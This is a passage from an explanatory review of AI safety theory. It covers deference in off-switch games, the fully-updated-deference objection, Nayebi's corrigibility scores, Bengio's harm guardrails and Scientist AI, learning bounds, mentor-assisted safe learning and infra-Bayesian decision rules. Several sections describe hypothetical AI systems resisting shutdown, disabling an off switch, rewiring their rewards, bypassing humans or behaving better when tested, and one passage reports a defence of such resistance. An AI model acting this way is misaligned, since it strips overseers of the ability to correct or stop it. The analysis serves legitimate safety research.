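If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask, and they earn 1. If the human can see the whole number, the AI should run code A without asking, and they earn 4/3. If the AI still asked every time, the human would refuse on version 1.0 and agree on the other two. They would earn only 7/6, because refusing on version 1.0 blocks both code A, which is worth 1 there, and code B. If the AI runs code A without asking, they gain that 1, and the human can still stop code B on version 1.0.

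Limited communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the AI goes from always asking to almost never asking when it is allowed one extra message. Unlimited communication removes the problem. If the AI in the first file game could tell the human which type of code it had, it could leave every decision to them, and they would earn 2.

In all these games the AI bypasses the human for the human's own benefit, so its behaviour isn't harmful by the standards of the model. But an AI with mistaken beliefs about what people want would reason the same way, and people who lack its information would find it hard to tell the difference.

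### Does deference end once the AI has learned enough?

Rob has less reason to ask as it learns more about Alice's preferences. If Rob concluded from Alice's past trips that the hotel was worth between −1 and 99 to her, asking would be only 0.005 better than booking without asking, and an error rate of about one in ten thousand would cancel that advantage. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach.

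Suppose an AI gives equal probability to three accounts of what people value, and no outcome is good according to all three. It starts to act on one of them, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and infers that this account is wrong, which leaves two. If a compromise between those two would score 50 whichever is correct, while people left to themselves would score 70 because they know which one is correct, the AI should let them shut it down.

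But the AI may also be able to avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which account is correct, and then act on that account. If this would score 95, the AI should resist shutdown. The off-switch game leaves this option out because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to, and then decide. If an AI can foresee what it will eventually conclude, it has a reason to resist from the start.

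Making an AI believe that it can't learn people's values by watching them doesn't make it defer. The AI defers only because it thinks people's actions reflect their values, and if they do, it can learn those values by watching. If some of its uncertainty can never be resolved, it will average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a single fixed utility function.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so once it has settled on one, it has no further reason to ask humans what they prefer.

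Defenders of the approach reply that the AI in Arbital's example may be right to resist shutdown. If its prior includes people's true values and it updates correctly, people would be better off if it kept running. The danger arises when the prior leaves those values out. On this view, the objection combines two familiar problems, misspecification and the difficulty of building AI systems with accurate beliefs, and has little to do with deference.

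That argument seems correct, but making it means conceding the point critics care about most. Many of them want an AI to accept correction because they don't expect anyone to write down a prior that leads to the right values. Uncertainty can't protect people from a bad prior if the AI stops deferring once it has learned everything its prior allows. And if someone did find a prior that led to the right values, it might be safer to use it to learn those values and check them before giving them to a powerful agent.

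A more modest defence is that full updating may be a long way off. An AI that still has a lot to learn about people has a reason to consult them, and researchers might improve their models of human values as AI systems become more capable. Uncertainty would then be useful for a time, but it would stop giving the most capable systems a reason to defer, and their mistakes would be the hardest to correct.

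### Rewarding deference directly

Other researchers try to make AI systems accept shutdown without relying on the systems' uncertainty about human values. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed how to make some learning algorithms safely interruptible, so that repeated interruptions don't distort what they learn. Their guarantee holds only in the long run.

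Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from an impossibility result. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction. In an influential definition by Soares and others, a corrigible AI shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't cause its own shutdown, makes sure that any AI it creates also obeys, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi proves that an agent that simply maximizes the expected sum of one reward can't meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. These environments have three special features:

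- Shutting down earns zero reward from then on.
- The agent can rewire its rewards, which fixes every later reward at more than twice the normal maximum.
- Some catastrophic states earn positive reward, although people consider them terrible.

The proof compares the total reward from each course of action. Carrying on beats shutting down whenever its expected reward is positive. Rewiring beats any normal behaviour. If ordinary rewards are at most 1, the rewired reward is 2.1, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before, rewiring yields a total of 21, while normal behaviour yields at most 10. Nayebi then adds a valuable resource that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and the best policy is to go through the catastrophe to get it.

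The result is narrower than it sounds because it depends mostly on the special features. An agent that judged the future by its current goals, rather than by the reward it would later receive, would have no reason to rewire itself. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward function, so it doesn't rule out deference based on uncertainty about human values.

Nayebi's alternative gives an assistant five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, leaving other options open, and doing its task. The assistant maximizes their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that safety always comes first. For example, suppose the task score runs from −1 to 1, the score for leaving options open is either 0 or −1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises the first score from −1 to 1, which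 adds 14 to the total. Even if waiting made the scores for truth, open options and the task as bad as possible, that would subtract only 13.

In the one-round off-switch game with private information, this assistant's best policy is therefore always to wait, whatever it believes about human values and however irrational the human is. It can also tell the truth about what it knows, so in the first file game the human could make every decision well. It still maximizes the expected value of a single number. It defers because it is rewarded directly for deferring, and the one-round game has no action that changes the rewards.

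Benavoli and colleagues go further and make a shutdown instruction infinitely more important than any task, so no task, however valuable, can outweigh it. This violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

Nayebi also proves a version for assistants that learn their scores imperfectly. The chance of an unsafe action, a lie or an irreversible step is at most

(*c* + 4*m*) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

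where *c* is how far the assistant's plan falls short of the best one, *m* is the largest error in its learned total score, and the Δs are safety margins set by the weights. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so errors of 0.01 in both *c* and *m* allow a failure rate of up to about 12%. The error *m* has to be small for every possible history, including ones unlike anything in training, so the guarantee still depends on the learned model being right where nobody has checked it.

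Over many rounds, the assistant might gain enough later to make up for disobeying now. Larger weights alone are sure to prevent this only if the assistant values each round less than a third as much as the one before. For more patient assistants, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

An obedient assistant also isn't necessarily beneficial. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits for permission and tells the truth, but it still takes the harmful action because the human approves it.

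## What safety guarantees are possible with and without a correct prior?

People who approve a harmful action might have refused it if they had been warned. One proposal is a guardrail, a separate program that estimates how likely each of an AI's proposed actions is to cause harm and blocks those that are too risky. If the guardrail's estimates are good enough, an AI with mistaken goals could do much less damage.

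Proving that an agent is safe requires assumptions about the world. Bayesian proofs usually assume that the prior gives some weight to the truth. Frequentist guarantees hold for every environment in a stated class, regardless of prior beliefs, so their assumptions are about the class and where the data come from.

### The most worried member of the committee

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain their guardrail by imagining a committee. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If they vote on whether an action is dangerous, the right member may be outvoted. But if they adopt the highest risk estimate any member gives, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate.

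Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail also takes account of their posteriors. In the simplest version, the data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and adopts the estimate of the theory with the highest product. For example:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
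|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 20% | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |

The guardrail uses B's estimate of 20%, which is too cautious if A is true and not cautious enough if C is true. But with independent data, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1, as long as its prior was above zero and no two theories make the same predictions. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the guardrail can't underestimate the risk, because a less probable theory can have a higher product of posterior and harm probability only by predicting more harm. The proof doesn't show how much data this takes, so nobody can tell when the guarantee starts to apply.

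An AI's actions affect what it sees next, so its data are rarely independent, and the true theory may then never become the most probable one. Suppose two theories differ only in their predictions for the first observation. If that observation happens to favour the false theory, no later evidence will correct the mistake.

Bengio and colleagues show that the true theory is still unlikely to lose much of its weight. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1/posterior never increases. They compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty, since otherwise buying the stock and waiting would be profitable. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

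posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × prior of the true theory.

If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05%. In that case, a guardrail that uses the highest risk estimate from any theory with a posterior of at least 0.05% never underestimates a risk. The paper's version includes a few more theories, because it compares each theory's posterior only with the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it.

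This 95% is a frequentist probability, so it describes the data that the true theory would generate, not anyone's degree of belief. The prior still matters because it determines how many theories the guardrail must check. If a million theories start with equal weight, the guardrail can exclude a theory only after its posterior has fallen to about a twentieth of its prior. Until then, a single far-fetched theory can block almost any action.

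If the true theory has no prior weight, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. Even with independent data, the posterior may then settle on theories that predict ordinary events well but are wrong about a rare kind of harm. Someone setting the guardrail's threshold also needs to know roughly how much weight the true theory has, without knowing which theory it is.

The cautious approach helps with one problem that more data can't solve. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will occur, and another predicts when a sensor will record harm. No evidence can distinguish the two theories as long as the sensor works, and if the sensor fails, the data will favour the second. A sufficiently cautious guardrail will probably use both theories. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

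### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever is described by ten yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of features it has that count toward the payout. The agent doesn't know which features count, so it initially assigns equal probability to all 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. Payouts vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the levers with the highest average payouts are also the most dangerous. Without an explosion, the episode ends after 25 pulls.

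The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent die when it blocked only pulls with more than a 10% risk of explosion, because the risks of the allowed pulls accumulated. Over 25 pulls, a 10% risk on each gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The performance of the guardrail for dependent data depended heavily on α, the share of the posterior a theory needs before the guardrail uses it. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates of harm.

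According to the theorem, this guardrail should avoid underestimating the risk in at least 1 − 1,024α of cases. That is about 90% when α is 0.0001, but when α is 0.001 the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With larger values of α, the guardrail did much better than this bound. But it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding, and its good overall record came from the safer levers.

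This experiment had 1,024 candidate theories, including the true one, and a computer could check them all. For realistic models, Bengio and colleagues regard calculating the posterior and finding a cautious theory quickly as open problems. They also regard it as an open problem how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing a system called Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Scientist AI is meant to predict what will happen without having any goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that such a predictor would be safe.

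Their design starts by rewriting the training data. "X is true" becomes "this author wrote that X is true", unless X is something like a direct measurement or a proven theorem. The predictor then has to estimate whether X is true as part of explaining why the author wrote it, which is meant to stop it from merely imitating people. Training never rewards it for what happens after somebody uses its predictions. Separate code controls how the predictions are used, and withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the probability of a specified harm by too much.

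The main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. Sort all possible predictors into bands according to how well they meet the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

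If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training doesn't reward predictors for being dangerous. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

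This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, *R* could be far larger. A single false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, might cause all 10,000 errors at once. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is small.

The 2024 bounds concerned real-world harm, so they required the prior to give the true theory some weight. The new theorem doesn't require this because it measures danger using the posterior. It therefore offers some protection against hidden goals, but not against real hazards that the data and prior lead the posterior to underestimate.

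LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio thinks even a safe method could be misused for political reasons, and Fortune (2026) reports that LawZero has set up a board partly to deal with this.

### How many examples are enough for a million hypotheses?

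Statistical learning theory can provide guarantees without a prior. Suppose a developer has a million candidate rules for telling dangerous requests from safe ones, and a set of correctly labelled examples drawn independently from the same source as the requests the chosen rule will later classify.

In the realizable case, one of the rules is perfect, and the developer picks any rule that gets every example right. A rule with an error rate above ε gets *n* examples right with a probability of at most e^(−ε*n*). With *N* rules, the chance that any such bad rule survives is at most *N* times this. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

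*n* = (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For a million rules, with ε and δ both at 0.01, this is (13.8 + 4.6)/0.01, or roughly 1,850. There is then at least a 99% chance that the chosen rule will be wrong about no more than 1% of future requests.

The developer can also use a prior here without believing it. If each rule has a weight *w* and the weights sum to at most 1, ln(1/*w*) replaces ln *N* in the bound for that rule. A rule that takes 20 bits to describe therefore also needs about 1,850 examples. A poorly chosen prior increases the number of examples needed for good rules, but the guarantee still holds.

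If none of the rules is perfect, the developer needs an agnostic guarantee, which compares the chosen rule with the best one available. This means estimating every rule's error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, an estimate from *n* examples is off by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). Estimating all the error rates to within ε therefore takes

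*n* = ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²)

examples, or about 96,000 with the same numbers as before. The number is so much larger because a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule, and it takes a lot of data to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 31%.

If the estimate of each rule's error rate can be off by one percentage point, the rule that looks best could be two points worse than the one that is best. Reducing this gap to one point takes about 382,000 examples. And if the best of the million rules is wrong 30% of the time, the guarantee is only that the developer's choice won't be wrong much more often than that.

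### Three thousand tests without a failure

Testing one finished system is simpler. If a system fails 0.1% of the time, its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So if a system passes all 3,000, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*.

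The 95% describes how often the tests catch a faulty system, not how likely a system that passes is to be safe. Suppose testers examine 1,000 systems, of which 990 fail 0.1% of the time and ten never fail. All ten perfect systems will pass, along with about 49 of the others. The tests have caught 95% of the faulty systems, but about five in six of the systems that passed are faulty. To work out the chance that a particular system is safe, the testers also need a prior for how common safe systems were before testing.

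The limit may also be too high to be useful. With a limit of 0.1%, a system that people use a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

The rule applies only to cases like those tested, so it doesn't cover new kinds of requests, attackers looking for weaknesses, or systems that behave better when they recognize a test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI models can do this.

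### Betting with a million tipsters

The sample bounds assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, argues in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that frequentist methods don't always need such strong assumptions. In Steinhardt's example, someone who bets on horses after seeing other people's bets can be sure of doing nearly as well in the long run as the best of those bettors, without knowing anything about horses.

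One way to do this is an algorithm called Hedge. It gives each of *N* tipsters the same weight, and before each race it copies one of them, chosen at random in proportion to their weights. After the race, it multiplies each tipster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η controls how quickly it learns. If losses are between 0 and 1 and the bettor sets η well, the expected total loss over *T* races exceeds that of the best tipster by at most

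√(*T* × ln *N* / 2).

For a million tipsters and 10,000 races, that is about 263, or less than 0.03 per race, even if someone fixes the races.

Hedge closely resembles Bayesian updating, and its weights change exactly as they would under Bayes' rule if the tipsters give probabilities, the loss is log loss and η is 1. The 20-bit bound on the universal prior's losses is also a guarantee of this kind, and Steinhardt describes a frequentist version of Solomonoff's method. The disagreement is therefore partly about what justifies these algorithms rather than which ones to use.

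Bayesians have several objections to relying on guarantees that don't require a correct prior. A guarantee of doing almost as well as the best available expert is little comfort if every expert does badly, and an agent with relevant knowledge should use it. The complete class theorem also implies that, under suitable conditions, any undominated method acts as if it had a prior, so perhaps it is better to choose the prior openly. Finally, someone deciding whether to switch on a particular system wants to know how likely that system is to be safe, and a guarantee about a method's long-run performance doesn't provide that probability.

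Steinhardt rejects the usual arguments that Bayesian methods are optimal. The complete class theorem doesn't help anyone find a good prior or calculate with it. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that the strongest theorems in favour of Bayesian methods assume that a decent frequentist method would succeed, and that statisticians have generally made discoveries by looking for techniques that work.

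For safety, the frequentist guarantee is most valuable when nobody has a prior they would trust with people's lives. But Bayesians also have a serious objection, that a guardrail that does as well as the best of a million rules is still bad if all of those rules are bad.

### Why every guarantee has to assume something

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method is better than the others when averaged over all possible worlds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of request, each either safe or dangerous, and a learner has seen the correct labels for 500. If every pattern of labels is equally likely, those 500 labels contain no information about the rest, so any method will mislabel half of the other 500 on average.

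Bayesians can't avoid this by using a uniform prior over the patterns, because that prior treats each label as an independent coin toss. They have to treat some patterns as more likely than others. Frequentists have to limit the class, because choosing among all 2^1,000 possible patterns would require almost 70,000 examples under the realizable formula, even though there are only 1,000 kinds of request.

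Limiting the class works less well when the learner has to act. Each labelled example tests all million rules at once, which is why 1,850 examples can be enough. But an agent trying to open a lock with 20 two-position switches faces about a million combinations, and each attempt tests only one, so it needs about half a million attempts on average.

The agent needs only about 20 attempts if it can make the realizability assumption that the lock clicks whenever it sets the next switch correctly. An agnostic guarantee would instead require the agent to do nearly as well as someone who knew the best combination, even if the clicks meant nothing.

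Kosoy and Pathak note that agnostic reinforcement learning usually requires an infeasible amount of data, so faster computers wouldn't solve the problem. In learning from labelled examples, computation is more often the obstacle, because finding the best imperfect rule can be infeasible even when finding a perfect one would be easy.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) discusses other ways to relax realizability. One is to accept a guarantee that weakens as the distance between the real environment and the nearest model grows. But this usually requires the model to be nearly right everywhere, and realistic models often fail in unfamiliar conditions. Another is to let the environment change unpredictably between attempts and compare the agent with the best action in hindsight, but for one family of problems, regret by this standard grows exponentially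 with the length of each attempt. Appel and Kosoy prefer partial hypotheses, like those of Kosoy and Pathak.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Most regret bounds allow an agent to make any number of mistakes, as long as they become rare. This makes sense only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that has two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where its reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where its reward is low forever. The agent gets only one try and can't tell beforehand which action is which.

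Theorists usually avoid this problem by resetting the agent periodically or by assuming that it can always get back to where it was. Some compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in Hell counts as a success, as BayesExp does in a trap. A prior would give a Bayesian agent a reason to prefer one of the actions, but if the prior is wrong, the agent will find out only after it has taken an action it can't undo.

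*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act by itself or ask a mentor what to do in each round. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of its chances in each round. The agent never observes these chances, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

They also assume that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. More precisely, copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance *d* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* × *d*, for some constant *L*.

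These assumptions aren't enough. Suppose the situations are points on a line, divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss has determined which. The other action carries a small risk of catastrophe, which peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section. The mentor always knows the safe action. An agent that spends a million rounds here and asks about only 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000. Its average risk is about 1 in 90,000 per round, but its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

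Plaut and colleagues prove that a construction like this exists for every agent that asks the mentor less and less often. In the worst case, as the number of rounds grows, the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The positive result assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. How simple the class has to be depends on how the situations are chosen. If the mentor always picks one action above some threshold and the other below it, an agent can easily learn the threshold from random cases. But an adversary can make the agent wrong every time by always choosing a case in the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie.

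The algorithm runs a version of Hedge on the policies in the class, and learns from occasional random questions to the mentor. It also asks whenever the situation is unfamiliar, meaning not close to any earlier one in which the mentor took the action that Hedge now recommends. Hedge makes mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations makes each mistake small. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help.

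The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards when their actions can have permanent effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and acts independently, so ending up in Hell counts against the agent even if it then acts as well as possible. The proof splits the agent's shortfall into the loss from getting into worse situations than the mentor and the loss from acting worse than the mentor in the situations it reaches.

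Both algorithms ask far more questions when situations differ in many ways. The table shows the share of rounds in which the agent asks, according to the proven rates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions in which situations differ | 2024 algorithm, one million rounds | 2025 algorithm, one million rounds | Rounds before the 2025 algorithm asks only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10^4 |
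| 3 | 37% | 18% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10^22 |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major unsolved problem in machine learning. If spots on an X-ray were dangerous only above 3 mm, for example, the agent would have to treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as very different. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce how many questions the agent needs to ask.

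Earlier work on agents that ask for help mostly used Bayesian inference, which requires a prior that includes the true world, or something close to it, and a posterior that a computer can calculate. Plaut and colleagues avoid both requirements, though they don't think researchers should give up on the Bayesian approach. Their method still assumes a kind of realizability, but only the mentor's policy has to be in the policy class, not the whole world. This assumption is much more plausible. If the mentor is a doctor, for example, the doctor's way of treating patients is far simpler than the patients themselves. But the agent is only guaranteed to become nearly as safe as its mentor, so if the doctor doesn't recognize a danger, the agent may not avoid it either.

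## What changes when one probability is replaced by a set of probabilities?

An agent can learn from a doctor without a complete model of the patients, and infra-Bayesianism extends this idea to learning in general. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Kosoy and Appel, 2020) introduced the theory. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes the parts of the world that the agent can model and leaves the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every second bit is 0" can be true even if no computer program could generate the other bits, so the agent can believe it without believing that the world is simple.

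A single probability distribution can't leave anything open, because it gives some probability to every possible sequence. A set of distributions can.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red marble is 1/3, but the probability of a blue one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. An agent can represent this belief with a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means it includes its boundary.

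The lower expectation of a bet *f* is its worst expected value over the credal set *C*:

E̲(*f*) = min E*ₚ*(*f*), over all distributions *p* in *C*

The maximin rule chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. For bets on Ellsberg's urn with a prize of £1, the values are:

| Winning colours | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33p | 33p |
| Blue | 0p | 67p |
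| Red or yellow | 33p | 100p |
| Blue or yellow | 67p | 67p |

A maximin agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefers a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Many people in experiments choose the same way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), although some studies have found this pattern to be rarer than researchers thought. No precise prior fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to both, and under expected utility theory, adding the same color to both bets can't reverse a preference.

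The philosopher Isaac Levi gave credal sets their name, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around them. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms about preferences. They kept completeness and transitivity, weakened independence, and added uncertainty aversion. A maximin agent can therefore rank any two options even though it has no single prior. Levi's more permissive rule allows any option that is best according to at least one distribution in the set, so it often leaves several options open.

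The usual argument for credal sets is that a precise probability can be more specific than the evidence justifies. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why 40% would be a better estimate than 60% for the chance that the next object is toothpaste. Gilboa argues more generally, in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014), that rationality doesn't imply Bayesianism.

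Bayesians reply that a precise prior can also distinguish ignorance from knowledge. Under Laplace's rule, a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed both have a 1/2 chance of heads. But one more head raises the probability to only 50.5% for the tossed coin, and to 67% for the untossed one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this response to new evidence represents the difference between the coins but doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar one.

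### A bet against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a game against a powerful predictor called Omega. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega knows the answers and decides which question to ask. The player can bet on yes or no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

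Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bets don't affect the answers or which question Omega asks. Whatever else he believes about Omega, he then thinks one side of the bet has at least an even chance of winning. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he bets. But Omega can predict what he will say. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His average result per round is

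1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475.

Bob can stop losing money if he drops his assumption. Suppose he gives a 1% prior to the hypothesis that he will be wrong three times in four whatever he bets, and 99% to the hypothesis that his chances are even. Each loss multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each win halves them. He stops betting once the first hypothesis's probability passes 9.5%, which takes roughly 20 rounds and costs him about $9.

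This way out means accepting a causal structure that the post calls odd, but it isn't very odd, since Bob's plan does affect which question Omega asks. The game is a good argument against ruling out such influence in advance, but it doesn't refute Bayesian updating. Bob still has to think of the right hypothesis before he plays, and another opponent might exploit him in a way he hadn't considered.

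Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, doesn't have to work out what Omega is doing. Her credal set contains every distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely, with any rule for choosing the question. If she plans to bet yes whichever question is asked, one of those rules is to ask a question whose answer is no whenever at least one of the answers is no. Under that rule she would lose 47.5 cents a round. Every other plan that involves betting has a similar worst case, so she refuses to bet and loses nothing. None of the rules for choosing the question involves predicting her. Maximin has the same effect as a predictor because she evaluates each plan by the worst case for that plan.

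Refusing costs her 5 cents a round if Omega chooses at random. Either player could also bet safely by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, since random bets are right half the time on both questions. Diffractor and Vanessa leave such coins out of the basic theory because an agent may not always have a source of randomness that nothing in its environment can read.

Infra-Bayesians can also model predictors directly. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the player to leave the transparent box, and nothing otherwise. Diffractor and Vanessa solve this with the Nirvana trick. The agent considers a world where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty, and imagines an infinite reward in any world where its choice contradicts the prediction. If it takes only the opaque box, the worst case is that the box is full, which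 is worth $10. If it takes both, the worst case is that the opaque box is empty, which leaves $1, so it takes only the opaque box. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* extends the theory to repeated versions of this and several related problems.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a working agent on the same payoffs. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, leaving the transparent box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. But the researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it was uncertain only about the prediction. It succeeded by comparing whole policies, which an agent with a precise prior could also do.

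### Remembering what might have happened

The obvious way to update a credal set is to conditionalize every distribution in it. This can make an agent abandon a good plan. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, and it has no probabilities for which:

| Coin | Agent's answer | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
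|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. This is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees at least 0.5. Matching the coin is worth 1 in COPY but 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

If the coin lands heads, an agent that conditionalizes in the obvious way sees that either answer could earn 0, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If REVERSE HEADS gave 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads, the agent would even prefer to break the plan.

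The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of two extra numbers for each environment. One is the probability that the environment gave to what the agent saw. The other is an offset, which is the reward the agent would have expected from the branches it has now ruled out. The agent values an action in each environment at

probability of the evidence × expected reward from now on + offset

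and then takes the minimum. In this case the probability is 1/2 in both environments. The offset is 0.5 in COPY, where saying "tails" after tails would have earned 1 half the time, and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is therefore worth 1 or 0.25, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 or 0.75. The agent says "tails", as it planned.

Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. Kosoy and Appel's main contribution was combining such methods with reinforcement learning. If each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues confirmed that their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in this case.

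The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on things that can no longer happen. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, explains that preferences like those in Ellsberg's urn can't satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency means sticking to a plan that was best in advance. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes consequentialism as ignoring the history of the decision tree when making a choice. Expected utility maximizers can satisfy both. Infra-Bayesians keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism, much as Thornley's egg owner refuses a trade because of an offer it turned down earlier. Gustafsson's objection that past options are irrelevant to a rational choice applies here too. The agent also can't separate its beliefs from its goals, because the offset is an amount of expected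 reward.

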